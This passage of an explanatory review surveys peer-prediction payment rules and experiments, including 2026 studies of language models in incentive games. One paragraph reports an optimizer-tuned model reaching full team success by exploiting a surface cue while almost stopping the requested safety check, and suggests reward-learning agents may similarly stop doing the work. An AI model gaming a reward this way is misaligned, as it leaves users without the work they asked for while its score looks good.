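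Correlated agreement requires the payer to find out which pairs of labels occur together more often than chance. Witt and colleagues remove this requirement with *knowledge-free correlated agreement*, which assumes that only identical labels occur together more often than chance. The payer can then use Dasgupta and Ghosh's score. The assumption would fail for the essay graders, because "poor" from one grader makes "weak" from the other more likely.

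To apply the rule to model updates, the payer keeps only the sign of each entry, so each parameter becomes a task with two possible answers. The assumption then requires only that each client's signs be right more than half the time. Because the payer compares clients in pairs, it can calculate rewards immediately, and the computation grows linearly with the number of clients instead of quadratically.

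Correlated agreement can give full pay to a client that flips every sign, because its reports are still perfectly informative. Under the new rule, honest clients earn more than flippers as long as fewer than half of all clients flip.

Witt and colleagues tested the rule in several settings:

- **Handwritten digits.** They compared rewards with each client's Shapley value, which is its average contribution to the model over all the orders in which clients could join. The new rule came closer to this than correlated agreement did on average, and was orders of magnitude faster.
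- **Circuit boards.** Five clients trained a model on 672 images to detect missing components. A client with poor data received a lower reward, and the other four received similar amounts.
- **Language models.** Clients fine-tuned small sets of added weights for general language, finance, medicine and code. The assumption about signs held in all ten rounds in every domain. Clients that did no training earned about zero, and those that flipped signs earned strongly negative rewards.

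The researchers chose the clients' strategies, so these tests show only that the rule ranks known behaviors correctly. The proof assumes that reports from a client that does no work are unrelated to the truth, which is false if the client copies the signs of the last published update.

The payer also still needs to know the clients' accuracy to set the level of pay. With two equally common answers, Witt and colleagues' formula gives an honest client an average score of

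(1 − 2λ) × [½ − 2α(1 − α)]

per task, where α is the clients' error rate and λ is the share of clients that flip their answers. If nobody flips, the score is 0.32 when clients are right 90% of the time and 0.005 when they are right 55% of the time, so the payer would have to multiply payments by 64 to offer the same reward. Flippers reduce the reward further. If a task costs 0.1 and the payer pays the score itself, honest work at 90% accuracy stops covering its cost once 34% of clients flip, well before they reach half.

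## Whether agents behave as the analysis assumes

An equilibrium proof shows that an agent can't gain by being the only one to deviate. It doesn't show that real agents will find that equilibrium, and the simulations of the distance rule couldn't show it either, because the researchers set the sample sizes instead of letting the agents choose them. In experiments with people, payment by comparison with peers made some participants work harder but led others to agree on answers that ignored what they had seen.

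### Working for a small bet

*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) tested a rule for yes-or-no questions. The payer announces what share of people it expects to answer "yes". A respondent who answers "yes" earns the actual share minus the expected share, and one who answers "no" earns the expected share minus the actual share. Someone who has looked and found "yes" should expect more "yes" answers than the payer announced, so an honest answer has a positive expected payoff. Someone who hasn't looked expects to earn zero from either answer.

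In the first experiment, 210 US students on the online platform Prolific saw ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls. A coin flip had selected one box in each pair, and the students had to pick it. They could first see a ball drawn from the selected box, but only if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Everyone received £3.25. One group received nothing more, and another gained 20p for each correct pick and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third group placed bets. If the expected share for a box was 60% and 82% of the others picked it, a student who picked it gained 22p. The paper's regression implies these rates of effort:

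| Payment | Students | Did the counting | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 68 | 72% | £3.25 |
| Peer betting | 70 | 88% | £3.34 |
| Pay for accuracy | 72 | 94% | £3.50 |

Peer betting raised effort by 16 percentage points (14 after adjusting for age and other factors), while accuracy pay raised it by 23. Students who saw a ball usually picked the box it pointed to. Those who skipped the counting picked the left box at a rate close to the announced share, as one of the rule's equilibria predicts. In that equilibrium, if a fraction T of respondents is idle, looking is worth 1 − T times as much to the rest as it would be if nobody were idle.

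The flat-fee group's results cast doubt on the theory. Agents who cared only about money would have skipped every grid, but these students completed nearly three-quarters of them. The basic fee was also unrelated to the effort of counting, so the experiment tests the incentive to work but not budget balance.

In the second experiment, 692 students in the UK responded to statements about eight situations that Covid-19 guidance advised against, such as sharing an elevator. The experiment ran over three weeks in autumn 2020, and the first week's 50 participants supplied the initial expected shares. Later participants received a flat £1.75 or £0.75 plus £1 to bet with. For statements worded "at least once in the last 7 days", betting raised the share of "true" answers from about 32% to 43% in one week and from 33% to 41% in the next. Showing the previous week's answers without bets had no significant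 effect. For statements worded "at least twice", betting had no significant effect.

More admissions probably mean more honesty, since people tend to hide such behavior, but nobody could check the answers. Expecting the rate to rise would also have given a student a reason to answer "true". Response times, the only measure of effort, were clearly longer under betting in one week but not in the other. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee's 2024 version, *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, presented this experiment only as evidence that the method was feasible. The 2025 version concludes that betting encourages people to reveal what they know.

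### More accurate grading in one quiz out of three

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, pay more for matching on a rare answer than on a common one. If a fraction R(x) of all reports on similar tasks give the answer x, an agent who reports x receives

α × (1/R(x) − 1) for a match with a peer, and −α otherwise

where α sets the size of the payments. An agent who reports x without looking matches with probability R(x), so it expects zero. In the collection where 80% of the pictures show cats, honest agents report "cat" 74% of the time. With α = 1, a match on "cat" then pays 0.35 and a match on "tiger" pays 2.85. Honest agents earn 0.53 on average, while agents who all report "cat" earn nothing.

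The researchers tried the rule in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Students earned bonus points for grading one another's quiz answers against the correct solutions, and the researchers compared their grades with those of the teaching assistants. One group received a constant bonus, another earned points for matching a peer, and the third earned points under the new rule. The groups swapped rules after each quiz.

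The first two quizzes, in which each student graded four partial solutions, showed no significant differences. For the third, the researchers raised the number to ten and found these error rates:

| Rule | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Peer truth serum | 16 | 6.88% |
| Pay for matching a peer | 16 | 10.48% |
| Constant bonus | 14 | 11.98% |

The quiz provides encouraging but weak evidence for the new rule. Its advantage had p-values of 0.026 over matching and 0.050 over the constant bonus, but a standard correction for three comparisons would require values below about 0.017. Each rule also had only one group of students, so the group with the lowest error rate may have contained better graders.

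The researchers added α to every score to avoid negative bonuses. A student who guessed could therefore expect about half the maximum bonus, another example of what limited liability costs the payer.

Plain matching didn't significantly improve on the constant bonus here, but it has done better elsewhere. Radanovic and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and Fu in which workers counted the nouns in word lists. Paying them to match a random peer improved accuracy more than paying them to match known answers.

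### Workers who agreed on an uninformative answer

The most discouraging evidence comes from *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), which ran games with about 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Players imagined collecting candy on Halloween from a house of unknown type. One type of house gave out 20% M&M's and 80% gummy bears, and the other gave out 70% M&M's and 30% gummy bears. In each round, every player in a group privately received one candy from the same house and could then claim it was either kind. Groups of three or four stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could see a summary of the others' past claims but could not talk to each other. They received $1 plus their average reward per round.

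The researchers tried four payment rules, all with an honest equilibrium:

| Rule | Games | Honest play pays | Uninformative equilibrium pays | Games that reached it | Games that reached honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | 103 | 0.91 | 1.50 on M&M's | 46% | About 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | 104 | 0.98 | 1.50 on either candy | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Agreeing with two of three others pays most | 103 | 0.90 | 1.50 for three players, 0.90 for the fourth | Under 5% | None |
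| Unanimity pays little | 103 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under 2% | None |

Under the second rule, players settled on gummy bears much more often than on M&M's, although both paid the same. Gummy bears were slightly more common, so players who began honestly saw more claims of gummy bears and then coordinated on them. The last two rules largely prevented uninformative agreement but didn't produce honest equilibria, and only 20% and 16% of players were honest throughout.

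Another 411 people played alone for a fixed 0.90 per round, and two-thirds of them reported honestly in every round. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest choice under flat pay, while the other payment rules prompted players to look for a better strategy. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because the flat-fee players also had no group to watch or coordinate with.

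### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Peer betting, boxes | Peer truth serum, quizzes | *Trick or Treat* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an informed answer | Counting zeros | Careful grading | None |
| Interaction | One pick per pair of boxes | Separate quizzes | 20 or 30 rounds in a fixed group |
| Pay if everyone gives the same invented answer | No bonus | About half the maximum bonus | 0.15 to 1.50 in the games with such an equilibrium |
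| Result compared with flat pay | More effort | Fewer errors in one quiz | Less honesty |

In *Trick or Treat*, payment couldn't increase effort because the information was free. It could only leave honesty unchanged or reduce it. The players also had many rounds in which to learn what their partners would claim. In the first two games they had a strong reason to coordinate, whereas peer betting cancels all bets if everyone gives the same answer. (A group could get around this by having one member dissent.)

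High pay for agreement can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also failed when unanimity paid only 0.15. No experiment varied the cost of information, the repetition and the payment rule separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

In the ten-agent case, work takes effort, as in the box experiment, but the agents meet every round and earn nearly twice as much from identical invented reports as from honest ones. Coordinating on a gradient with many entries is harder than coordinating on one of two candies, unless the agents think of an obvious vector such as all zeros.

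### Language models and costly effort

Two experiments from 2026 examine how language models respond to incentives to cooperate, but neither tests payment by agreement. In one, pay depends on whether a team succeeds, and in the other, payments and other responses can depend directly on what the players did.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game on Holmström's theory of teams. An agent can answer an easy question and earn 0.35, or give that up and pay a cost k to discover which of its partner's options is unsafe. In one test, Malenfant scripted the partner so that the team earned 1 if the agent bought the information and nothing otherwise. An agent that receives a share α of this reward gains by buying the information only if

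α > 0.35 + k

Five models each made 3,015 decisions across nine values of k. GPT-5.6 Sol (average error 0.013), Claude Opus 4.8 (0.030) and Nemotron-3 Ultra (0.024) switched to buying the information close to the predicted share. Sol never bought it when its share was 0.05 below the predicted value and always did when its share was 0.05 above.

The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, bought it more than half the time at every setting. Fable bought it in 98% of the cases where buying meant a loss, and Opus did in 46%. All five models answered questions about the payoffs almost perfectly, so they weren't misreading the game. In their explanations, Fable and Opus sometimes put the partner's safety above their own loss.

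Without a scripted partner, each agent earns 0.65 − k if both buy the information, and an agent that switches to the easy question earns 0.50, so buying is an equilibrium only when k is at most 0.15. But if neither buys, each earns 0.35, so both do better by buying whenever k is below 0.30. Sol bought the information 99% of the time at k = 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40, which fits the pair's joint interest better than the equilibrium. Fable bought it only 6% of the time at 0.15, even though it had almost always helped the scripted partner at a loss. A model's behavior in one version of a game may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

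Malenfant also let an optimizer rewrite Muse's instructions to raise its score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while purchases of information fell from 51% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the option with the highest stated value was always the unsafe one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Agents that learn from rewards may similarly find a signal that takes little effort to observe, such as the bright backgrounds in the labelling example, and stop doing the requested work.

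Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Without any further mechanism, the models consistently refused to cooperate. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and remember past actions.
- **Reputation:** players meet new partners and see their histories.
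- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them, following a published plan.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on their actions.

A theorem in the paper shows that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium. If some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, the modified game has an equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. Contracts and mediation worked best for the models, while cooperation under repetition fell sharply when partners varied. Cooperation became more common when the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models spread. So the existence of a cooperative equilibrium was a poor predictor of how often these models would cooperate.

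### Learning from past payments

Agents that don't work out the equilibrium might still learn it from their pay. In the picture example at t = 1, working pays more than guessing only if more than 31% of peers work. If agents who take part gradually move to whichever choice pays more, the share who work grows if it starts above 31% and shrinks to zero if it starts below. At t = 5, the threshold is 6%. A steeper rule therefore makes it easier for a group to learn to work, but it also increases the fines.

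The distance rule has no such dividing line, because eight points is the best positive number whatever the others do. But payments are noisy, so an agent would need many rounds to learn this from its own pay. With single-number reports and Gaussian errors, it would need about 180 rounds at each size before the difference in average pay between four and eight points was twice its standard error, and about 70,000 to tell seven points from eight. Agents who learn only from their own payments may therefore avoid serious shirking without ever settling on exactly eight.

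Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a convergence result for a different rule in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*. Several language models judge whether answers are correct. For each pair of judges, the payer splits the tasks into two halves. In each half, it counts how often each combination of verdicts occurs, multiplies the two counts of agreement, and subtracts the product of the two counts of disagreement. It then multiplies the results from the two halves to get the score. With eight tasks, two judges who are each right 90% of the time on an even mix of correct and incorrect answers score 3.69 on average, while a judge who ignores the answers averages zero.

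After each round, an algorithm makes the verdicts that raise a judge's expected score more likely. The theorem says that if the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate, the judges' final behavior, and not only its average over time, converges to honest reporting. It relies on several assumptions:

- The judges start close to honesty, and their expected scores are concave there.
- All tasks come from the same distribution, and each judge treats them alike.
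- The judges' errors are independent once the correct answer is known.
- Forming a judgment costs nothing.

Whether a judge learns to be honest depends on where it starts. Suppose a judge reports its true opinion with probability a when it thinks an answer is correct and b when it thinks the answer is wrong. Its expected score is proportional to (a + b − 1)². A judge that starts with a + b above 1 learns to be honest, but one that starts below 1 learns to reverse every verdict, which earns the same score. This case also violates the concavity assumption, because the square curves upward, although small adjustments still lead to honesty from a nearby start.

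If forming a judgment took effort, a group that started out making little effort could also become idle, because a judge earns almost nothing from being compared with peers whose reports carry little information. The theorem therefore doesn't show that agents will learn to work.

In experiments, three small models served as judges. On one set of science questions, their majority vote was right 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the best alternative method. The judges' individual accuracy rose from 57–83% to 85–86%. But the algorithm changed their probabilities directly, so the experiments test a way of combining models more than how agents respond to pay.

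### Payments that depend on past rounds

In *Distributed Learning with Strategic Users*, Akbay and Zhang (2022) let the payer use repeated rounds to its own advantage. In each round, a user either exerts effort and sends a real gradient, with noise added for privacy, or exerts none and sends pure noise. The payer pays either a fixed reward or nothing, and can't impose fines.

The payer pays with a probability that depends on whether it paid the user last time and whether the user appears to have cooperated this time. These probabilities follow a *zero-determinant strategy*, which fixes a linear relation between the user's long-run average payoff and the payer's, whatever the user does. With suitable probabilities, the user can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more often, so its best response is to cooperate in every round.

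Since the payer can't see effort, it averages all the reports, scales the result to allow for users who sent noise, and checks whether each report points far enough in the same direction. The test mislabels some reports, so the payer has to correct for its errors. Suppose the test labels 84% of real gradients and 16% of noise reports as cooperative, and the payer wants to pay cooperators 80% of the time and others 20% of the time. It must then pay 94% of the users labeled cooperative and 6% of the rest.

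These errors also raise the price of effort. If pay depends only on the current label, the formula for limited liability gives a minimum average payment of 0.84/(0.84 − 0.16), or 1.23 times the cost of the work. The test is also too crude to use for requesting a particular sample size, because an average of one data point often has roughly the same direction as an average of eight.

The paper's convergence theorem is about the model being trained. It takes the users' strategies as given and requires that, under the payer's design, they cooperate more than half the time. The average squared gradient then falls over time to a level that is lower with more users. The payer must know how likely the users are to cooperate in order to scale its estimate, and the users must not collude.

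The analysis of classification errors also assumes that the estimated gradient is at least twice as large as the noise along its direction. The figures of 84% and 16% apply when it is exactly twice as large. As the model approaches its best performance, the true gradient shrinks but the noise added for privacy does not necessarily shrink with it, so the payer may no longer be able to tell work from noise.
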